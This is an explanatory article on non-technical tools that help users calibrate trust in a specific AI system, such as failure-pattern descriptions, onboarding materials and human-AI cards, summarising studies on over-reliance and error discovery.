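# Non-technical tools for helping users calibrate trust in a specific AI system

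## What calibrated trust is and which tools count as non-technical

Non-technical tools for trust calibration are materials that help people decide when to rely on a particular artificial intelligence (AI) system and when to use their own judgement. They include demonstrations of the system, practice cases, plain descriptions of its failures and prompts that appear during the work. Users learn from them what the system does well and badly, without having to learn how it computes its answers. For example, a radiologist might learn that a scan-reading system often misses small fractures in children, or a driver might learn that a lane-keeping system loses the road markings in heavy rain.

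The ideas behind calibrated trust predate modern AI and come from research on automation, where operators sometimes followed a faulty machine and sometimes ignored a sound one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the concern back to the 1980s and mentions a 1987 model by Bonnie Muir for calibrating people's trust in decision aids. Many researchers still start from the definitions in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004).

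### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, as Lee and See define it, is a user's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Reliance is what the user does: accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output. Lee and See distinguished the two because trust is not the only thing that affects what a user does. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Users may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, point out that a user may do so simply to reduce their workload. A tool can therefore correct what people think of a system without changing how they use it, so anyone who measures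 its effect has to decide whether to measure trust or reliance.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs, and Lee and See's example is paper mill operators who would not use automated controllers. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

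Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is their term for how finely trust distinguishes better performance from worse. A user with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Some studies in the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed found something like this: people rated reliable systems above unreliable ones, but they overrated the unreliable ones and underrated the reliable ones. Lee and See's third term, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or situation rather than to the whole system. Specificity matters most to a user working on a particular case, so in practice calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs on that kind of case.

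Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, note that researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. One of the papers defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people used correct predictions and ignored wrong ones, which is a measure of reliance.

Trust can also match a system's quality by luck. Someone who trusts a good system because of its polished design has the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and might well keep trusting the system if it got worse. Some authors therefore call trust warranted only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Wischnewski and colleagues list reputation and human-like appearance among the things that raise trust without affecting reliability. They also excluded studies that only tried to raise or lower trust from their survey, because nobody can tell whether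 more trust is an improvement without knowing how good the system is. Similarly, a tutorial that makes users more willing to accept a bad system's outputs has failed, even if they liked it.

A tool has to change the user's mental model, or picture, of the system. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) write in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust requires this picture to include what the system can do, under what conditions it is likely to succeed, and where it fails. People without such a picture fall back on rules of thumb, earlier attitudes and surface cues.

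### Why the average accuracy is not enough

Developers often summarize a system's quality by its average accuracy, which leaves out how accuracy varies across cases. In a hypothetical example, a clinician reads 100 X-rays with the help of an AI system, 60 from adults and 40 from children. The system is right on 95% of the adult scans and 50% of the children's. Working alone, the clinician is right on 70% of each group.

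| What the clinician does | Adult scans correct (of 60) | Children's scans correct (of 40) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Always follows the system | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Follows it on adult scans only | 57 | 28 | 85 |

The system's average accuracy is 77%. A clinician who knows only this does best to follow the system every time, since it is more accurate than the clinician's own 70%, but will then accept 20 wrong readings of children's scans. Following it on a random 77 of the 100 scans, to match its average accuracy, gives only about 75 correct readings. Improving from 77 to 85 depends on knowing where the errors lie. "This system is right on only half of children's scans" is a behaviour description, a plain statement of how well a system performs on a named kind of case. It also identifies a failure pattern, a group of cases on which the system errs unusually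 often.

The general rule is to go with whichever of the two, system or person, is more accurate on each kind of case. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the cases, and the system and the person are right on it at rates $a_k$ and $h_k$, then the best team accuracy (the share of final decisions that are correct when a person works with the system) that this rule can give is

$$\sum_k w_k \max(a_k, h_k) = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.85.$$

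This gain depends on the person being better than the system at some kind of case. If the clinician got only 45% of the children's scans right, the best policy would be to follow the system on every scan, and a warning about children's scans would at most be a reason to ask a colleague. The person also has to recognise the kind of case, or even an accurate description of the system's failures will be of little use. A patient's age is easy to look up, but many differences between cases are harder to see. If the clinician sorts each scan into the right kind with probability $p$, the expected total is $62 + 23p$, which is 85 with perfect sorting and about 80 when four scans in five are sorted correctly. Below about 65%, the clinician would do better to always follow the system.

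Even with perfect sorting, calibrated trust does not make reliance perfectly appropriate. The clinician still accepts three wrong readings of adult scans and sets aside the system's readings of children's scans, half of which are right. A clinician who could spot every wrong output would get about 93 scans right, assuming the same 70% accuracy on the 23 scans that the system gets wrong. Knowing the kind of case shows where errors are more likely but not which outputs are wrong, so closing the remaining gap depends on checking individual outputs.

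### How people use a chatbot without such help

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether users notice bad outputs unaided. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and the right one takes some thought. Of the 359 participants in their first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short justification either way.

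Participants opened the chatbot on a little over half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, which is not much better than working alone. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, and it did not fall significantly among those who had been given more wrong answers.

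The 79.8% covers only the trials on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but because Shaw and Nave planted the errors themselves, its age matters less than it would in a test of the model's abilities. A bigger limit for the question of calibration tools is that they placed the errors at random, so there was no failure pattern to learn, and the only sure way to catch a wrong answer was to solve the puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that people without help are poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but it cannot show that a description of the system's weak spots would have helped.

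Motivation and feedback help users calibrate their trust, but only partly. In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw, and solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without a chatbot. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which caused the improvement.

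Later experiments support this finding. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave wrong AI advice to people who could leave questions unanswered. In one experiment, 310 people answered six questions, with or without the option of consulting an AI model. The advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when it was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. It seems to have discouraged them from declining to answer, which is a sensible response in an unfamiliar area.

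### Where the boundary lies

Lee and See distinguish between performance information, which describes what the automation does and how reliably, and process information, which describes how it operates. The same distinction separates non-technical tools, which help users learn when a system works, from technical explanations, which help them learn why it gave an output. Methods for producing technical explanations are called explainable AI (XAI). A typical one highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

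In the X-ray example, a heat map over the bone would be a technical explanation. The clinician who looks at it still has to work out whether the reading is likely to be correct. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users generally have to turn process information into an estimate of performance themselves, and that they differ in how well they can do it. With the sentence about children's scans, the clinician doesn't have to make that estimate, but does have to trust that someone tested the system properly.

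Haritz and colleagues argue that users who don't understand how a system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. They have a point, because a list of weak spots covers only the cases somebody has thought to test, and understanding the mechanism might help with a case nobody foresaw. But they say calibrated trust requires a functional understanding (what the system can do, when it succeeds and where it fails), and people can learn these things directly. Lee and See thought trust was most important when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical.

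Whether a tool counts as non-technical depends on what reaches the user. Developers may use a clustering algorithm or a second AI model to find a system's failures, but if the user receives one sentence about its failures on children's scans, the tool is non-technical for that user. An explanation of which features of the image drove the output is still technical, even if it is a sentence in simple English.

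Some material is hard to classify as technical or non-technical. The model itself computes the confidence figure shown beside an output, but Wischnewski and colleagues class that figure with performance information because it bears on how far to trust the output, not on how the system produced it. Tutorials often mix technical and non-technical material. The planning grid on the training company ShadowBox's page *Artificial Intelligence* has one cell for how a system works, and the other cells cover how it fails, how to make it work and how the user gets confused. A short remark on the cause of a weakness, such as that the developers had few children's scans to train on, may make the weakness easier to remember. It belongs in a non-technical tool as long as its purpose is to help the user predict failures.

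General AI literacy does not count because it is not about a specific system. In the school programme that Haritz and colleagues propose, pupils sort animal cards by their features, draw the sorting as a decision tree and then write it as code. This teaches them something about how classifiers go wrong, but not that a particular hospital's system is weak on children's scans. General literacy may well complement knowledge of a specific system, since a user who has it might be readier to look for weak spots. Haritz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin in which lessons about machine learning made lay people more discerning in their reliance, not simply more trusting. They acknowledge that their own programme's effect on calibration is untested.

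The makers of a tool for one system have to find the failures users should know about, introduce the system to new users, teach them with cases, rules or demonstrations, and support them as they work. After that, they have to keep the material current as the system changes, measure whether it improved people's decisions, and compare the result with what explainable AI achieves.

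## Finding the failures that users should know about

A system that errs on one case in ten can make thousands of errors in a year, more than any user could memorise. Whoever prepares a calibration tool therefore has to pick a few failure patterns that are common, serious and simple enough to remember. Real systems can be as uneven as the hypothetical X-ray reader. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a standard set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

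### Which failures people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a system's failures learnable. They call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary." They expected people to learn a boundary more easily if a short rule describes it (parsimony), if that rule separates errors cleanly from successes (low stochasticity), and if each case has few features to keep track of (low dimensionality).

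They tested this with a game on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers at a simulated assembly line decided whether each object was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless answers.

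Workers slowly came closer to the best possible play as they saw more objects. One worker, whose version of Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong decisions before about round 45. Telling this worker that "Marvin fails on small circles" might have prevented many of those losses, though the experiment did not test this.

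Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two separate kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also fell as the number of visible features rose. But adding a condition to a single rule for when Marvin failed raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. This suggests that users handle one fairly detailed rule better than two separate ones.

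Workers did worse when Marvin also failed on objects outside the rule. In three conditions Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, and the share of workers making the best choice rose over time. In a fourth, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this result. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent more than computing, so even a worker who knew the rule had little reason to trust Marvin. Still, the fourth condition most resembles real systems, which make some errors everywhere. Workers also found out after every object whether they had chosen well, which made the game easier than most real work.

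### Coverage and error ratio

Developers also need a way to compare candidate groups of cases. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases in the group divided by the number of right ones:

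$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong cases in the group}}{\text{all wrong cases}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong cases in the group}}{\text{right cases in the group}}.$$

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A group of 60 questions, all about converting dates between calendars, contains 24 of the errors. Its coverage is 24/100 = 0.24 and its error ratio is 24/36 = 0.67, so the system is wrong on 40% of the group. On the other 940 questions it is wrong about 8% of the time. A user who remembers this pattern can review about a quarter of all the errors by double-checking only 6% of the answers.

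Both measures are necessary, as a comparison with two other hypothetical groups from the same 1,000 questions shows.

| Group | Questions | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question that takes several steps | 500 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Converting dates between calendars | 60 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Converting leap-year dates before 1582 | 5 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.00 |

A warning about questions with several steps would cover most of the errors, but users who followed it would distrust half of the system's answers, and 86% of those are right. The warning about leap years before 1582 is very reliable but would hardly ever apply.

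Zeng and colleagues have a similar concern, and their method, EvalTree, is one way to find the right level of detail. It sorts test questions into a tree of skills, from broad to narrow, and uses a statistical test at each branch to check whether accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a skill as a weakness only if the narrower skills beneath it are also weak, ignoring any with too few questions to judge. If a model does badly at algebra overall but handles the four basic operations well, a warning about all of algebra would be too broad, so the method searches further down the tree and may report "abstract algebra" instead.

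### How the stakes set the threshold

The error ratio at which a group deserves a warning depends on how serious the errors are. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. They note that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, could well justify a warning in medical diagnosis, even though it might seem too low to bother users with.

The payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' game make it possible to work out a threshold. Let $g$ be the gain from accepting a right answer and $c$ the loss from accepting a wrong one, both compared with doing the task without the system. If the system is right with probability $p$, accepting its answer pays only when $pg > (1-p)c$, or

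$$\frac{1-p}{p} < \frac{g}{c}.$$

The left-hand side is the error ratio. In the game, $g/c$ is 4/16 = 0.25, so workers should accept Marvin's answers only on kinds of object where its error ratio is below 0.25, meaning it is right more than 80% of the time. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the threshold would be 1, and workers should accept any recommendation that was more likely right than wrong. Workers therefore need a warning about the calendar group, which has a ratio of 0.67, when a wrong answer costs 16 cents but not when it costs 4.

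Real costs are harder to estimate, and Stringham and colleagues recommend setting thresholds together with the people affected. Alternatively, they suggest testing the teaching at several thresholds, which is more thorough but could be prohibitively expensive. Coverage is also limited because it counts every error equally. A group containing two wrong drug doses matters more than one containing ten misspelt names, but coverage would reflect this only if a developer weighted the errors by the harm they do.

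### Whether teachable groups exist

Stringham and colleagues then checked whether real models have groups of errors worth teaching users about. One of their test sets, MathCAMPS, contains 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five standards, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had an error ratio that high on only one standard, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A GPT-4o user would therefore have less to learn, but would be warned about a much smaller share of the model's errors.

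Those counts are now out of date, but later work suggests that the trend continued. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for failures instead of relying on a fixed test. An LLM writes new questions with checkable answers, either on new topics or as variations on questions that the tested model got wrong. Across successive generations of GPT and Mistral models, the failures formed fewer, tighter clusters and shifted to niche subjects, such as the hyperfine splitting of energy levels in atoms. A warning about hyperfine splitting is useless to most users, although a physicist might want it.

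A short list of known failures can also mean that nobody has looked hard enough. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, Huang and colleagues found four clusters of failures with existing benchmarks and ten with their search. However, searching for errors does not show how often users will encounter them, so developers still need a sample of ordinary use to calculate coverage. Many failures also fit no pattern: the clustering treated between 32% and 51% of failures as noise across the five models for which Huang and colleagues report that share.

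### Finding where people's reliance should change

The error ratio describes only the system. As the X-ray example showed, a warning helps only if the user can do better than the system on the cases it covers. A warning is also wasted on users who already ignore the system on those cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes both points into account with an algorithm, IntegrAI, that looks for regions of the data where people should change how they rely on the system.

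The method starts with data on both people and the AI system. In one task, Mozannar and colleagues asked people whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. They recorded people's answers without help, the system's answers, and whether people pressed a "Use AI" button when the system's help was available. The button presses show how people tended to rely on the system before any teaching. Because this data is expensive to collect, the researchers obtained it for 400 images and trained a statistical model to predict what people would have done on the rest, so most of the data on people was estimated.

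The algorithm then converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places cases with similar content close together. A region contains all the cases within a given radius of a central point. The algorithm can also stretch or shrink each dimension, so that some aspects of the content affect the distance more than others. Each region has one recommendation, either to use the system's answer or to ignore it.

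To choose among possible regions, the algorithm calculates how much people would gain by following the recommendation instead of their habit. For a region $N$, the gain is

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left( \ell_i^{\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\text{rule}} \right),$$

where the loss $\ell_i$ can simply be 1 for a wrong final decision on case $i$ and 0 for a right one. The gain is then the number of errors that the recommendation would prevent. Suppose a region has 100 images, of which the system gets 90 right and people alone get 70 right. If people use the system on a random 20% of the images, they will get about $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 70 = 74$ right. Following the advice to use the system there would raise this to 90, a gain of 16. If they already used it on every image, the gain would be zero and the region would not be worth a lesson.

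A region also has to be suitable for teaching. In one set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, which excludes very rare cases and regions too broad to tell users much. At least 80% of the cases in a region had to call for the same decision, a requirement that serves the same purpose as Bansal and colleagues' advice to keep error boundaries clean. Each region also had to produce a minimum gain. The algorithm adds regions one at a time and recalculates the gain after each, so errors that an earlier region already prevents don't count toward a new region's gain.

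### Putting a region into words

A region in an embedding space is only a set of numbers, so a second algorithm describes it in a sentence. Participants in earlier work by some of the same researchers had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately.

The algorithm first obtains a short text for each case, such as an image caption. It then prompts an LLM with 15 random examples from inside the region and 5 from outside to write a description that distinguishes the two groups. Next, it compares the description with the cases to look for two counterexamples, the case outside the region that most resembles the description and the case inside that least resembles it. It adds both to the next prompt, and the LLM writes a new description.

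Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of images that show highways at night without cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and various weather conditions, but not the lack of cars, because captions mention cars only when an image contains them. The search then found a counterexample outside the region, a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds of revision, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway at night. A user who learned only the first version would have applied the advice to crowded highways too.

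In a test on photographs that all contained one kind of object, giving the LLM examples from outside the region made its descriptions more precise. With them, it described a set of apple pictures as "apple" instead of "fruit". Further rounds of counterexamples helped only slightly.

Some of Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions for the traffic-light task were much vaguer. One referred to "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any picture in a collection of road scenes, and several others overlapped heavily with it. People did improve at the task after the teaching, but this description can hardly have helped them decide when to rely on the system. The descriptions for a second task, answering exam questions, were mostly clearer because many named a subject, such as psychology or anatomy.

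### How well automated methods recover known patterns

A fair test of a discovery method needs failures that are known in advance. Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AI systems with planted strengths and weaknesses, then compared the regions that IntegrAI found with the planted ones. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level, IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on photographs of objects and 0.02 on road images. It beat rival methods on the first two, but all three scores are low. On real data, automatically following IntegrAI's recommendations gave error rates similar to or lower than those of rival methods. A region can therefore be useful without matching any category that a person would recognise, but such a region is hard to describe.

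Stringham and colleagues tested how well descriptions from four methods matched known failure patterns. The known patterns were the labelled groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, for five models on MathCAMPS and for GPT-3.5 Turbo on exam questions in mathematics and health. Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that a model got wrong and instructs it to describe what they have in common. D5 contrasts the wrong answers with the right ones. IntegrAI and a method based on Mapper graphs first group the questions by their embeddings. Another LLM scored the match between each known pattern and the closest description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's.

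| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.6 |
| D5 | 2.40 | 3.43 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | 2.40 | 3.13 | 2.9 |
| Mapper graphs | 1.67 | 4.53 | 3.2 |

The simplest method did best on average. Stringham and colleagues describe its scores as close to 4, which is accurate for several of the seven combinations of model and test but too high for the rest. Adding the tested model's written reasoning to the input gave IntegrAI its best score, 3.25, but made some of the other descriptions shift towards general remarks about a problem's complexity or number of steps.

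These scores may be somewhat unfair to IntegrAI, which is meant to find gaps between people and an AI system, not one model's errors. The test also measures only whether a method finds the known patterns, so a method would lose no points for adding several false ones, which users would also have to learn. Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree more strictly, with ten planted weaknesses and a score that falls with both missed and false patterns. EvalTree beat two earlier methods at most list lengths. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in Stringham and colleagues' tests, so a current model might well do better.

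Newer tools tend to group errors by how the model fails instead of by the question's topic. *ProbeLLM* adds a description of the mistake to each question before clustering, and compares failures with similar questions that the model got right to see where a pattern stops. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) presents a general classification of LLM errors, built from 83 models and 35 datasets, and a method for making one for a particular setting. Such classifications help developers, who can see the mistake, but users have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they know that it is wrong. A pattern like "loses track of a condition in the question" is useful to them only if they can tell which questions carry that risk.

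### What a wrong pattern does to teaching

Stringham and colleagues checked some descriptions by hand to see what the scores mean for teaching. Descriptions that scored 4 generally had enough detail to teach. Those that scored 3 often left out something important and were sometimes misleading, and those that scored 2 were too inaccurate to be useful. For example, one known weakness was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 4 mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. One that scored 2 mentioned complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", which would have warned users about the wrong problems.

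Such a mistake can leave users worse off than if they had been taught nothing. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the tool's description points to 60 ordinary questions instead of the 60 about calendars. Users who follow the advice will set aside about 55 right answers to those ordinary questions to avoid about 5 wrong ones. They will still accept the 24 wrong answers about calendars, perhaps more readily than before because the tool did not warn them.

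Users can also misapply an accurate description. After Stringham and colleagues taught people that a model did well on sociology, many seem to have extended the lesson to questions about moral scenarios, where the accuracy of their predictions about the model fell from 64% to 12%. Developers can check for this problem before teaching users anything. Zeng and colleagues give an LLM each description, have it pick the questions that match from a fresh test set, and measure how well the tested model does on them. Prospective users could pick the questions instead, which would show whether the cases they choose are the ones the system fails on.

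## What to tell users before they start

Onboarding is everything users read, watch and practise before they use a system for real. It usually begins with a short introduction, and developers must choose what to include. Failure patterns are an obvious choice, but users also ask for a lot of other information, some of which does little to help them decide when to rely on the system.

### What people ask about a system

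In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the system did well and badly, what medical point of view it reflected, and what its developers had optimized it for. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as the standards a colleague applies.

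The same group's later case study, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail on these wishes. Pathologists want to know, for example, whether the system sees the patient's history, who labelled the training data, and whether it tends to grade cancers too severely or too leniently. The answers help them interpret a disagreement with the system. If a system that usually grades too severely gives a low grade, that grade deserves extra weight.

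People without medical or technical training ask for somewhat different things. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined using AI to price a house, predict their risk of diabetes, learn to recognise birds for an exam, or drive a car they were thinking of buying. Most wanted to know the system's test accuracy before they would trust it, and some wanted to try it themselves. For the self-driving car, they asked about tests in many conditions, especially extreme cases such as a pedestrian running into the road. Participants who were worried about bias asked whether the training data included people like them.

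Some participants who could not judge the evidence also looked for substitutes, such as the size of the training dataset, the company's reputation or a government's approval. These may be sensible reasons to try a system, but they don't show where it fails. Participants also misunderstood some of the information they asked for. Almost all understood an accuracy percentage, but many struggled with the margin of error on a house price, and some misread a graph of the training data even after the researchers had explained it. Jin and colleagues used paper prototypes, so their interviews show what people think they need but not whether it improves their decisions.

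### Turning test results into advice

When Cai and colleagues prepared an introduction for pathologists, they found that standard performance figures were of little use. Two common ones are precision, the share of a system's positive findings that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Pathologists couldn't use such figures to decide how to work with the system, because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. A more useful question was, "If I think this is grade group 2, how likely am I to be grading too high, and how likely is the system?"

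Grade groups rank the severity of prostate cancer. The engineers found that the system was clearly better than general pathologists at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. The team therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to consider the system's suggestion carefully if it chooses group 1, because they may be about to grade too high. Pathologists can apply this advice without recognising any special feature of the tissue, because it depends only on their own doubt and the system's output.

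Other requests were harder to meet. Pathologists wanted to know how the system handled difficult kinds of sample, such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the data that way, and labelling is expensive. The team added these labels only later, when the model had stopped improving and the team needed to find out why. Knowledge of the system's odder mistakes, such as marking half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, was scattered among several engineers. The wording of questions also affected what engineers reported. When asked what information a model used, an engineer on another team answered "images and metadata." The researchers then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and learned that it had not been trained on how the disease progresses over time.

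The work on the introduction also led the team to retune the model to miss fewer tumours. Pathologists minded missed tumours much more than false alarms, because they could catch a false alarm on review but might never look at a tumour the system had missed.

Twenty pathologists then used the system in a study that included eight weeks of reviewing slides. They read the introduction beforehand and received a short summary every week. Of the 17 who gave feedback at the end, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. Those nine graded 71% of cases correctly without the system and 78% with it, while the others went from 69% to 72%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and the pathologists who remembered the advice may simply have been more attentive. But the two groups were about equally accurate without the system, so a difference in general skill is unlikely to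 explain the result. Even with the weekly summaries, eight of the 17 left out the most useful point, and one participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tools in use.

### The human-AI card

Mozannar and colleagues introduce users to the AI with a one-page "human-AI card", which contains what they consider the bare minimum users should know. It resembles a model card, a standard summary sheet for AI models, but adds figures on how well people do the same task. Users try a few examples on their own before reading the card. The card below is for spotting traffic lights in blurred road images.

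| Field | What it covers | Traffic-light example |
|---|---|---|
| AI input | What the system uses to make its prediction | A blurry image |
| AI output | What the user receives | Whether there is a traffic light, a box showing where, and a confidence score |
| Source of training data | Where the system's examples came from | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Source of pre-training data | Data behind any general model it builds on | Not listed |
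| Training objective | What the developers trained it to do | Detect traffic lights and other objects |
| Average AI performance | Overall accuracy or error rates | 78% |
| Average human performance | The same for people | 72% |
| Performance on subgroups | Kinds of case that differ from the average | By number of traffic lights: 86% with none, 62% with one to four, 90% with more than five. By scene: 75% in daytime or under cloud, 76% with few pedestrians, 83% without cars |

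The two averages are useful because they suggest following the system by default. The source of the training data is a hint to be careful elsewhere, for example on snowy country roads. The subgroup figures are less helpful. The lowest is 62%, for images with one to four traffic lights, but users cannot recognise these images until they have found the lights, which is the task itself. Under the template, the card should compare the system with people on each subgroup, but the finished card has only one accuracy figure for each. Images with few lights may be just as hard for people, in which case users would have no reason to ignore the system on them. The figures for daytime images and images with few pedestrians are so close to the average that they are hardly worth remembering.

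Users would find it easier to apply figures sorted by the system's output, since they can always see that. The card does not give the share of images that have no traffic light, but suppose it is half. For the average to be 78%, the system must then be right on 86% of the images without a light and 70% of those with one. Out of 100 images, it would give these answers:

| The system's answer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
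|---|---|---|---|
| There is a traffic light | 35 | 7 | 83% |
| There is no traffic light | 43 | 15 | 74% |

Under this assumption, the card could advise users to look again whenever the system finds no traffic light. Missing a light is also the more dangerous mistake for a driver.

### Correcting expectations that are too high

Introductions can also prepare people for a system that is worse than they expect. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways to do this with a Scheduling Assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People in a pretest expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy to 50%. One group saw a gauge showing 50%. Another saw four example sentences with the system's decision on each, including a request that it arguably missed ("Can we discuss in the morning?"). The third technique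 was a slider that let users choose between more detections and fewer false alarms.

The first experiment tested whether these techniques changed expectations, using the 116 of 150 recruits who passed an attention check. Those who saw the gauge lowered their estimate of the system's accuracy from about 77% to 68%, while the others ended at about 79%. The lowered estimate was still above the 50% accuracy they had just read about, perhaps partly because they had also just tried a short demonstration with four emails. The examples raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system from 5.4 to 5.9 on a 7-point scale, and the slider made them feel more in control, but neither result shows that they could predict the system's mistakes.

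In the second experiment, 325 people who passed the checks handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were 50% accurate, correctly handling five emails with meeting requests and five without. The first made eight false alarms and missed two requests, and the second made two false alarms and missed eight requests. Users estimated the first version's accuracy at about 71% and the second's at about 58%, and they were more willing to use the first. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a false alarm took little effort to handle, since users could ignore the highlight, whereas after a missed request they had to enter the meeting by hand.

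Both versions are 50% accurate, so users can't learn from that figure which kind of error to expect, and the two versions call for opposite advice. In the version with many false alarms, only 5 of 13 highlighted emails contained a real request, so users should be wary of the highlights. In the other, 5 of 7 highlights were right, but 8 of the 13 emails without a highlight contained a request, so users should read those emails with care.

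Overall, the three techniques did not significantly increase acceptance, which averaged 5.40 on a 7-point scale among people who saw one technique and 5.25 among those who saw none. Kocielnik and colleagues report a significant gain only for the version of the assistant with few false alarms. They measured whether people were satisfied with the assistant and willing to use it, but not whether their trust was better calibrated.

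### Stated and observed accuracy

Users can soon compare the accuracy figure they read at the start with their own experience. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier controlled experiments, including one by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), that the accuracy people observe often affects their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they read about.

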